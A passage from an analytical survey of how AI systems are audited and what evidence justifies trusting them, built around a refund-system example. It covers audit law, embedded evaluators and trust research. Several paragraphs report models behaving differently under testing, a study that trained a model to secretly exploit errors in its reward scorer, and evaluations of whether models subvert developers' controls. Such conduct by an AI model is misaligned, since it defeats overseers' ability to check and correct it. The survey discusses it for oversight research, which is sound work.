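| Logs, documents and staff | The prompt contained the March policy, and an employee opened the receipt before approving the letter | Whether the model would behave differently in a situation nobody has recorded |
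| Model internals | Changing a particular internal feature changes the verdict | Whether the shop follows its own procedures |

An auditor who sees only a system's outputs can work without the company's permission, and such audits can be effective. In 2018, *Gender Shades* tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photo and found error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the programs and found that all three companies had reduced those error rates, by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The comparison suggests that publicity helped, although five companies are too few to rule out other reasons.

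But a system may behave differently when somebody is testing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. It also argues that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally before release, and that many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. Apollo Research tests AI models for covert misbehaviour and wants to work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the refund system supports the point about controls, because no number of test claims would reveal that employees approve refusals without reading them.

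*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested what deeper access adds to an audit. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the program that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model requests and did not find it. Because only one team had this limited access, the experiment can't show whether the difference was due to access, skill or luck. The training data also contained documents describing the errors, which made the goal easier to find than a flaw that arose by accident.

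### New York City's hiring law

New York City has the best-studied legal requirement for outside audits of algorithms. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use this software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

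The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 still complies, though the figure could help someone suing for discrimination under another law. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks people who do the job well.

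For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some don't use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or is used to overrule a human conclusion. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law, and the title refers to this problem.

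In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the city's audits and concluded that the law had not created an effective audit system, partly because it did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed from employers and vendors.

New York State's comptroller examined New York City's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025). The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and received two between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's 311 telephone line misdirected three quarters of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

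Relying on complaints to enforce this law works poorly because rejected applicants can't see that software ranked them low, and they may not know that the employer should have told them about it.

### When auditors of the same thing disagree

Reviewers applied the same law to the same companies and reached counts of one and 17. The comptroller's figure covers potential violations, some of which might have had innocent explanations, but the gap is too large for a reader to treat either review as a neutral measurement.

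Auditors can also disagree because they use different standards. One example is COMPAS, which some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. According to Verma and colleagues, ProPublica journalists found in 2016 that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk at about twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups.

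Both findings can be true. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 200 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool labels 60% of the reoffenders high-risk, and 60% of the people it labels high-risk reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Labels that prove right | 300 | 120 |
| Labels that prove wrong | 200 | 80 |
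| Share of labels that prove right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 40% | 10% |

An auditor who checks the accuracy of the labels finds no difference, but one who checks how the tool treats people who don't reoffend finds a fourfold difference. More access wouldn't resolve this disagreement, so an auditor has to choose a standard before looking at the results and explain the choice.

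An audit's accuracy also depends on who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

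The researchers assigned auditors to a random selection of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. It also doesn't show that AI auditors falsify results, but employers in New York choose and pay their auditors, as the Gujarat factories did, and nobody routinely repeats the measurements.

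### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially.

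According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

The arrangement's first large product, METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, shows both the arrangement's value and its limits. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

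METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. One analysis of the growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9, while other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An auditor with excellent access can therefore still be quite uncertain.

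METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that redactions had occurred and describe the important ones in general terms. Readers therefore know that the conclusions depend on hidden evidence, but can't check whether they follow from it. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely even more on its judgement.

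METR's access revealed something the public could not have learned otherwise. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", but in the private version it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator stood at 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

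These terms are better than some earlier ones. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The unused veto still matters, because readers can't know whether it made the reviewers more cautious.

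OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have rather different jobs.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms that affect the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
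| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a later test of its monitoring planned | METR sets its priorities within that one run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

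Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI pays only for computing, equipment and workspace. It approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. Transluce keeps editorial control and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full findings, so at least one body outside the company's management can compare them with the public version. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

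Under another restriction, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects against publishing a misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what a critical employee can contribute. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work "an essential part" of the pilot.

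### Supporters and critics

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, since OpenAI acted voluntarily, but argues that the programme falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which seems fair because the work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff. It may still make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust them.

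Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the companies it assesses. METR has disclosed those ties, and it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline the work. Gyges also objects that METR's authority at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

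Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms. The lack of a veto addresses part of the criticism, and METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic about the warning threshold is some evidence of independence. The objection about authority remains. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners get their powers from law, and a bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

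Another worry is that nobody yet knows how to audit the most important claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore considers talk of auditing premature and argues that the evidence should be public so that researchers can develop standards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, in which developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. METR has also been careful about the word, saying in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything.

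### Grades of assurance

Auditors could show these differences by stating in their reports how strong their assurance is. Financial auditors already distinguish two grades. With limited assurance, the auditor reports having found nothing to suggest that a statement is wrong. With reasonable assurance, which takes much more work, the auditor reports that the statement is right in all important respects. A review of one internal document can support only something like limited assurance.

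*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of auditing for AI companies. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. This scale would discourage a company from presenting a six-week visit as a full inspection. But it could mislead if the level reflected only access and effort, because an auditor can have complete access and still lack a reliable test.

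Transluce will record its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. That lets readers compare assessments without reducing each to a single grade.

### What banks have learned about checking models

Banks have validated statistical models for decades, because an error in a model that prices loans can be ruinous. From 2011, the main US guidance was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a national bank regulator. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are competent, independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. These reviewers could work for the bank, so the guidance relied on separate roles within the bank as well as on outside examiners.

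Validation under SR 11-7 meant checking whether a model's design and assumptions made sense, monitoring the model in use, for instance by comparing it with other models, and comparing its predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of 14 if defaults are independent. If 310 borrowers default, either the model was wrong or something such as a recession made many borrowers default together.

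The refund shop could easily copy the division of roles by letting someone who did not build the system block its release. Comparing predictions with outcomes is harder. A bank eventually learns which borrowers default, but nothing that happens later will show the shop that it wrongly refused the kettle claim. Banks have the same problem with the applicants they reject.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, according to the newsletter *The Diligence Wall*. It quotes an OCC bulletin that calls generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and puts them outside the guidance's scope. SR 26-2 covers statistical methods that produce quantitative estimates, and banks won't face supervisory criticism solely for not following it.

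So the federal guidance covers how a US bank should validate a conventional credit-scoring formula, but not a language model that does a similar job. The bank's use of the language model is still subject to other law, such as the ban on discrimination in lending. Detailed rules for a new technology might soon be out of date, but its novelty is also a reason to check it more carefully.

Canada's banking regulator, by contrast, explicitly includes artificial intelligence and machine learning in its definition of a model in Guideline E-23, published in September 2025. The guideline will require federally regulated banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, rate their risks, and review and monitor them from design to retirement, with more scrutiny for riskier ones. It also covers models from outside suppliers. It takes effect on May 1, 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether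 institutions can validate a language model well enough to meet it.

### Power's criticism and the evidence that audits deter misconduct

The sociologist and accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can reward organisations for looking well controlled. The quality of teaching or medical care is hard to judge directly, so auditors inspect the organisation's own system of controls. The organisation responds by putting its effort into controls that leave a good paper trail. When auditors miss a scandal, people usually demand more audits. Verma and colleagues quote Power's earlier description of audit as an active process of "making things auditable".

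An audit of the refund system could accurately find that employees had approved all 900 refusals, even if they spent only four seconds on each letter and never opened a receipt. The shop would pass, but the customer with the kettle would be no better off. New York's law has a similar weakness, since an employer can comply by publishing a table of ratios, however bad they are.

Audits change behaviour when people expect someone to examine the work itself. Olken (2007) tested this in *Monitoring Corruption*, using road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Officials told randomly chosen villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated the real cost and compared it with the village's accounts. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage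 points.

Olken's result is strong evidence against the view that audits are only a ritual, although road construction is much easier to verify than the safety of an AI model. The result also gives Power some support, because project officials in the villages that expected an audit gave more of the jobs to their own relatives, which the accounts would not show as missing money.

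## Whether this evidence justifies trust

Suppose the shop passes an audit, keeps complete records and can replay every refusal. Whether the customer should now trust its refund system depends partly on what trust is. Scholars disagree about that, so they look for different evidence.

### Accounts of trust

Chien and Danks, who have one of the more demanding accounts of trust, say that people trust a system when they make themselves vulnerable to it because they justifiably expect it to support their relevant values. Accidental support isn't enough. If a software fault made the refund system approve every claim, the customer would get the money but would have had no good reason to trust the system. Because software may lack the intentions that this definition seems to require, Chien and Danks suggest either widening "the system" to include its designers and regulators, or asking which users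 have values that a particular system supports in a particular situation.

On this account, outcome consistency is good evidence if it concerns something the customer values, such as a fair verdict. A trace helps if it shows what the system favours, such as an instruction to refuse doubtful claims. Reproducing the letter word for word adds little.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović et al., 2021) defines trust as a person's belief that a system will keep to a contract, when the person also accepts the risk that it might not. The contract can be any useful behaviour, but people have to spell it out, because each contract needs its own evidence. Checking that "identical claims get identical verdicts" requires repeated runs, checking that "refusals follow the returns policy" requires a measured failure rate, and checking that "the shop records every refusal" requires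 a comparison with the email server. The European guidelines that the paper uses as a source of contracts list reproducibility under technical robustness, but auditability and redress under accountability.

Their contracts can be quite narrow. They imagine a model that is no more accurate than a coin toss. If an explanation shows that the model is usually right about certain loan applicants, a loan officer can trust it for those applicants despite its poor overall accuracy.

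Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a customer believes the refusal letter because of its confident tone, that trust isn't warranted, even if the refusal is correct. This condition matters because a person can expect a contract to hold for reasons unrelated to the system's trustworthiness, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out.

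The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people are justified in believing a computer simulation's results if the process usually gives correct ones, even though its steps are often too numerous for anyone to follow. Evidence of this reliability includes tests against known results, checks that the results survive changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. On this view, an AI system's logs would count mainly as a source for that history, and a replay would help confirm that the system in use is the one that was tested.

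The philosopher Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. Trust in the full sense requires someone who can care about the person depending on them or take responsibility for letting that person down, and a machine can do neither. People can still trust the individuals and institutions behind the machine. Failure rates would then help the customer decide whether to rely on the refund system, and open records, independent audits and a working appeals process would help them decide whether to trust the shop.

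This dispute is partly about terminology, since what Ryan calls reliance is close to what many engineers call trust. But the distinction is useful in practice because the customer needs evidence about both the shop's honesty and the model's quality. Honesty doesn't prevent a shop from running a poor model, and a dishonest shop can use an excellent one to apply an unfair policy.

### Removing randomness or letting users control it

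Chien and Danks argue that randomness weakens the usual grounds for trust. If a system does something unusual once in 10,000 outputs, a person who uses it ten times has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing. A friend's good experience is weak evidence for the same reason. Professional standards are also harder to apply to a system that might recommend different treatments for the same patient on different days.

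Chien and Danks consider two remedies and argue that neither is sufficient. A developer could remove the randomness that users see, so that the same request always gets the same answer, but this loses useful variety and can make one of several defensible answers look like the only correct one. The developer could instead let users choose how much variation to accept. A single control would treat variation in how the system interprets a request the same as variation in the details of its answer. Separate controls for each stage would overwhelm most users and could interact unpredictably.

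Their conclusion holds for the kettle, but mostly for other reasons. The customer doesn't need varied verdicts, but a system that always gives the same verdict can be wrong every time. The shop, not the customer, would probably control the setting for how much verdicts vary, and many hosted models no longer offer that setting.

The objections are also weaker when ordinary software makes the decision and the model only writes the letter reporting it, but this design works only where clear rules determine the decision.

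Chien and Danks disregard variation in details that don't matter to the user, but they count variation as random when the user doesn't know its cause. Their example is a sandwich-making robot that stops working in hot weather, which looks random to an owner who doesn't know that heat is the cause. Rounding errors that depend on server load can look random to a customer in the same way, so turning off sampling would not remove all the randomness that matters to the customer.

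They propose estimating the values built into each stage of the system, from the training data to the final filters, and comparing them with the user's values. They haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that it would need a lot of data and might produce estimates that don't resemble human values. They also say a system whose relevant values match the user's is trustworthy however random it is. That seems too strong, because a system could match the user's values on fair refunds and still misread a date. If accuracy is one of the relevant values, someone still has to measure how often the system fails.

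### Replacing the language model

Vandeventer and colleagues think engineers should stop trying to make language models safe for consequential numerical decisions, such as pricing insurance or allocating capital. They propose a "Large Quantitative Model", trained on a field's own records instead of text. It would contain an explicit map of those records, trace every output to the records behind it, give accurate estimates of its uncertainty and return no answer when it had too little evidence. A language model would only translate questions into queries and put the results into words.

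Their main mathematical argument is that a description loses information that no model can recover. Suppose a question has $m$ possible answers, and a description leaves $\eta$ bits of uncertainty about the right one. Any model that sees only the description then has an error probability of at least

$$\frac{\eta - 1}{\log_2(m-1)}$$

For example, a customer writes that the kettle arrived "about a month ago". Of 33 possible delivery dates, this description leaves eight equally likely, which is three bits of uncertainty. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2/5, or 40%. The real minimum is higher, even for a larger model, because a guess among eight equally likely dates is wrong seven times in eight.

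The argument is correct, but it doesn't apply if the prompt contains the order record, because then no uncertainty about the date remains. Vandeventer and colleagues reply that large sets of records don't fit in a prompt and that a model trained on prose handles numbers differently. The first problem affects a bank with millions of accounts, but not a shop looking up one order.

They also define a system as reproducible if the same input, settings and software version always give the same output, and say that sampling necessarily rules this out. But a deterministic server meets their definition if the seed counts as part of the input. They object that calibration has to be added to a language model from outside, for instance by conformal prediction, yet their own design gets its calibration from the same methods. Their best argument is about traceability. Each part of their map is a set of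 named records, so the sources of a result are easy to look up, but a complete list of sources doesn't show that the decision was right.

The evidence is thin so far. Vandeventer and colleagues' main example is a system that detects intruders moving through a computer network. A model of the network selected what to investigate, and a language model wrote the explanation. About 91% of the system's detections were correct, and it found 87% of the test intrusions. These results were compared with those of other network-based detectors, so they don't show that a language model would have made worse decisions. Vandeventer and colleagues also acknowledge that the system handles only one task and lacks the full traceability they want.

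Vandeventer and colleagues disagree with Chien and Danks less than it first appears. An insurer cares about the exact figure in a reserve estimate, so a change in that figure counts as relevant randomness under Chien and Danks's definition too. Vandeventer and colleagues also accept that a language model querying a traceable, calibrated tool would amount to the design they propose. A refund system that leaves the date calculation to ordinary software is already a small step toward that design.

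### Judging a system by its behaviour

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people don't need to see inside a model to decide whether to trust it. Doctors, for example, rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen reasons that trust concerns a contract, and that a contract can be written as a measurable test on a stated range of data. Someone who can run the model at will can carry out any such test without access to its inner workings.

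By this standard, a customer with one refusal letter has too little access, while a shop that can send thousands of test claims has enough. Shen also wants each conclusion limited to what the evidence supports. Researchers tested some early medical models on one hospital's patients and wrongly concluded that the models would work at another. The tests were fine, but they supported a claim only about the first hospital.

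The argument establishes less than it seems to, because a shop that can run any test still has to work out which tests to run, and it doesn't yet have next year's claims to test on. Shen concedes that testing can take "enormous effort". Outside testing can also miss things. In Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment, the one team without internal access failed to find the goal.

Shen treats models as deterministic because the seed can be part of the input. That isn't true of many hosted models, but the argument still holds because repeated runs can replace a fixed seed.

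Knowing how a model works internally can still save a lot of testing. Shen mentions an image classifier that recognised chocolate sauce partly by the presence of spoons. Anyone who knows this can predict that it will fail on photos of spoons without sauce. The claim in Shen's title that running the model is "necessary" goes too far, as the proofs about open-source software show.

### How much logs and tests should change a person's mind

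Shen expresses trustworthiness as the probability that a model will meet its contract, given the evidence. An invented example shows how much that probability can change with different evidence.

A customer thinks it equally likely that the refund system is good, failing once in 1,000 uses, or bad, failing once in 100. Logging software is cheap, so suppose 99% of good systems and 90% of bad ones have complete logs. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after seeing evidence $E$:

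$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid E)}{P(\text{bad} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{good})}{P(E \mid \text{bad})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For complete logs it is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so even odds become 1.1 to 1, a probability of 52%. Each row of the table starts again from even odds.

| Evidence | Probability if good | Probability if bad | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the system is good |
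|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 52% |
| Incomplete logs | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 100 clean independent tests | 0.90 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 500 clean independent tests | 0.61 | 0.007 | 92 | 99% |
| 500 independent tests with one failure | 0.30 | 0.03 | 9.1 | 90% |

Complete logs barely raise confidence that a system is good, because most bad systems have them too. Incomplete logs are much more informative, since they are ten times as common among bad systems as among good ones. If good and bad systems can reproduce their outputs equally well, a successful exact replay would leave confidence at 50%.

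The 99% depends heavily on the assumptions. If the 500 tests were ten claims run 50 times each, they might count as only ten tests, which would raise the confidence to 52%, no more than the logs did. The customer may also have overlooked a third kind of system, one that fails once in 300 uses. If all three kinds are equally likely at the start, 500 clean tests give only a 76% chance that the system is the best kind.

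Confidence also depends on what the customer believed before the tests. A customer who thinks that only one such system in 100 is good would be just 48% confident that this one is good after the 500 clean tests. In *Prior to Trust*, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2024) describe how such beliefs affect trust. On their first definition, which they compare to frequentist statistics, people trust a system if they have evidence that it behaves as they expect. For a random system, this means that each output comes up about as often as expected, so distributional reproducibility is direct evidence. Their second definition, which they compare to Bayesian statistics, also requires the output to fit what the person already believes.

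In their example, an image classifier with a good record labels a husky as a wolf. A novice accepts the label, but a dog trainer rejects it while still considering the classifier generally reliable. A customer whose receipt contradicts the refusal letter is in the same position as the trainer, and general evidence that the system works shouldn't persuade them to ignore the receipt.

### Incentives, correction and redress

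The example treats logs only as a sign of quality. A defender of record-keeping can reply that logs are valuable mostly because people can read them and act on them.

The 52% applies to a customer who knows only that the logs exist. If an independent reviewer draws 500 logged decisions at random and finds no mistakes, this is as strong as evidence from 500 tests with no mistakes, provided that the logs are complete and the reviewer would recognise a mistake. The logs make this evidence available, but someone has to review them to obtain it.

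Logs may also make systems better, because a shop has more reason to prevent mistakes when it knows customers can prove them. Suppose 50% of shops without usable records run a bad system, but only 30% do when customers can get the records. A customer who can get them could then start with 70% confidence that the system is good, instead of 50%, before seeing any tests. These figures are invented, but in the Indonesian road projects, officials stole less when they knew somebody would inspect the work.

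Finally, records can reduce the harm from a mistake. Suppose the kettle cost £40 and one refusal in 100 is wrong, so the average loss is 40p per refusal. If the records allow three quarters of the wrongly refused customers to get their money back, the average loss falls to 10p, not counting the time and trouble of complaining. A customer could reasonably depend on such a system even though it is no more accurate than before.

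This defence works only if somebody uses the records. Otherwise, logging becomes the kind of ritual that critics of auditing describe. Redress also helps less when the harm is permanent, as it can be after a wrong medical diagnosis.

### How people respond to the evidence

Good evidence should make people more willing to accept correct answers and less willing to accept wrong ones. If it only makes them more trusting in general, it can do harm. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct, and people accept 80% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. If adding citations raises both rates to 90%, people accept nine wrong answers instead of eight.

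In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 people chosen to resemble the US adult population. Participants read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime. Everyone saw the same text for each answer, but Li and Aral varied what appeared around it. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy the answer was, from 1 to 7.

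| Change to the presentation | Effect on average trust rating |
|---|---|
| Adding references | +0.09 |
| Highlighting text by how certain it was | −0.16 |
| Explaining how AI search works | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Replacing one valid reference with an invalid one | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Saying that few users found such answers helpful, instead of many | −0.21 |

References raised trust, and participants didn't noticeably lower their ratings when one reference was broken or irrelevant. The margin of error rules out a drop of more than about 0.05 points, roughly half of what the references added. Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid. That is a little broader than what they tested, because they changed only one reference in each answer, never all of them.

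References also have a small effect, less than a tenth of the typical spread between ratings. The percentages of satisfied users had more than twice that effect, although Li and Aral had picked them at random from 5% to 35% or from 65% to 95%. A shop that advertises a success rate might therefore gain trust even if it has not measured one.

The effect of highlighting is less clear. Marking well-supported statements in green and doubtful ones in orange should help people decide what to believe. Participants trusted the whole answer less, even when it contained both colours, which could be a sensible response to learning that some statements were doubtful. They rated only whole answers, so the experiment can't show whether they became better at telling right statements from wrong ones.

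*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in people's choices. Users asked their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for the answer they preferred. The study collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it.

Users preferred answers with more citations, and the preference was almost as strong for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). For either type, an advantage of one unit on the study's scale would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with preference. These are correlations, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways, and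 some citations that the checker classed as irrelevant were closely related to the claim. Still, the result gives providers little commercial reason to make citations accurate, and many cited pages don't support the claims attached to them.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) is more encouraging. It found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. Broken or worthless links presumably wouldn't have this effect, according to the study. It also found that people treat inconsistencies in an answer as a sign that it may be wrong. A system that always repeats the same answer could remove one such sign, because users would no longer see it contradict itself between runs.

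By 2026, researchers were testing more detailed forms of tracing. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) compared a tool that lets people follow and correct an agent's changes with an ordinary agent that makes changes and summarises them. Of its 16 participants, 69% said they check AI calculations by hand, and 75% worried about missing errors they would have caught when working manually. These are self-reports, and people may check less when they are busy.

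Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, measured how much people said they trusted AI-written text and how much they edited it. Their software splits an AI answer into separate claims, matches each with evidence in the source papers, and shows which claims lack support and which findings the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text with this tool and with an ordinary interface that showed only source citations. They reported significantly less trust after using the detailed tool, but they didn't change the text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think time pressure and a cluttered screen discouraged people from acting on their doubts.

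With 26 people, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation. It also measured reliance crudely, by how many characters people changed relative to the length of the text. Someone who checked every claim and found nothing wrong would appear to have relied on the AI completely. Correcting "30 days" to "90 days" would barely affect the measure, since it changes only one character.
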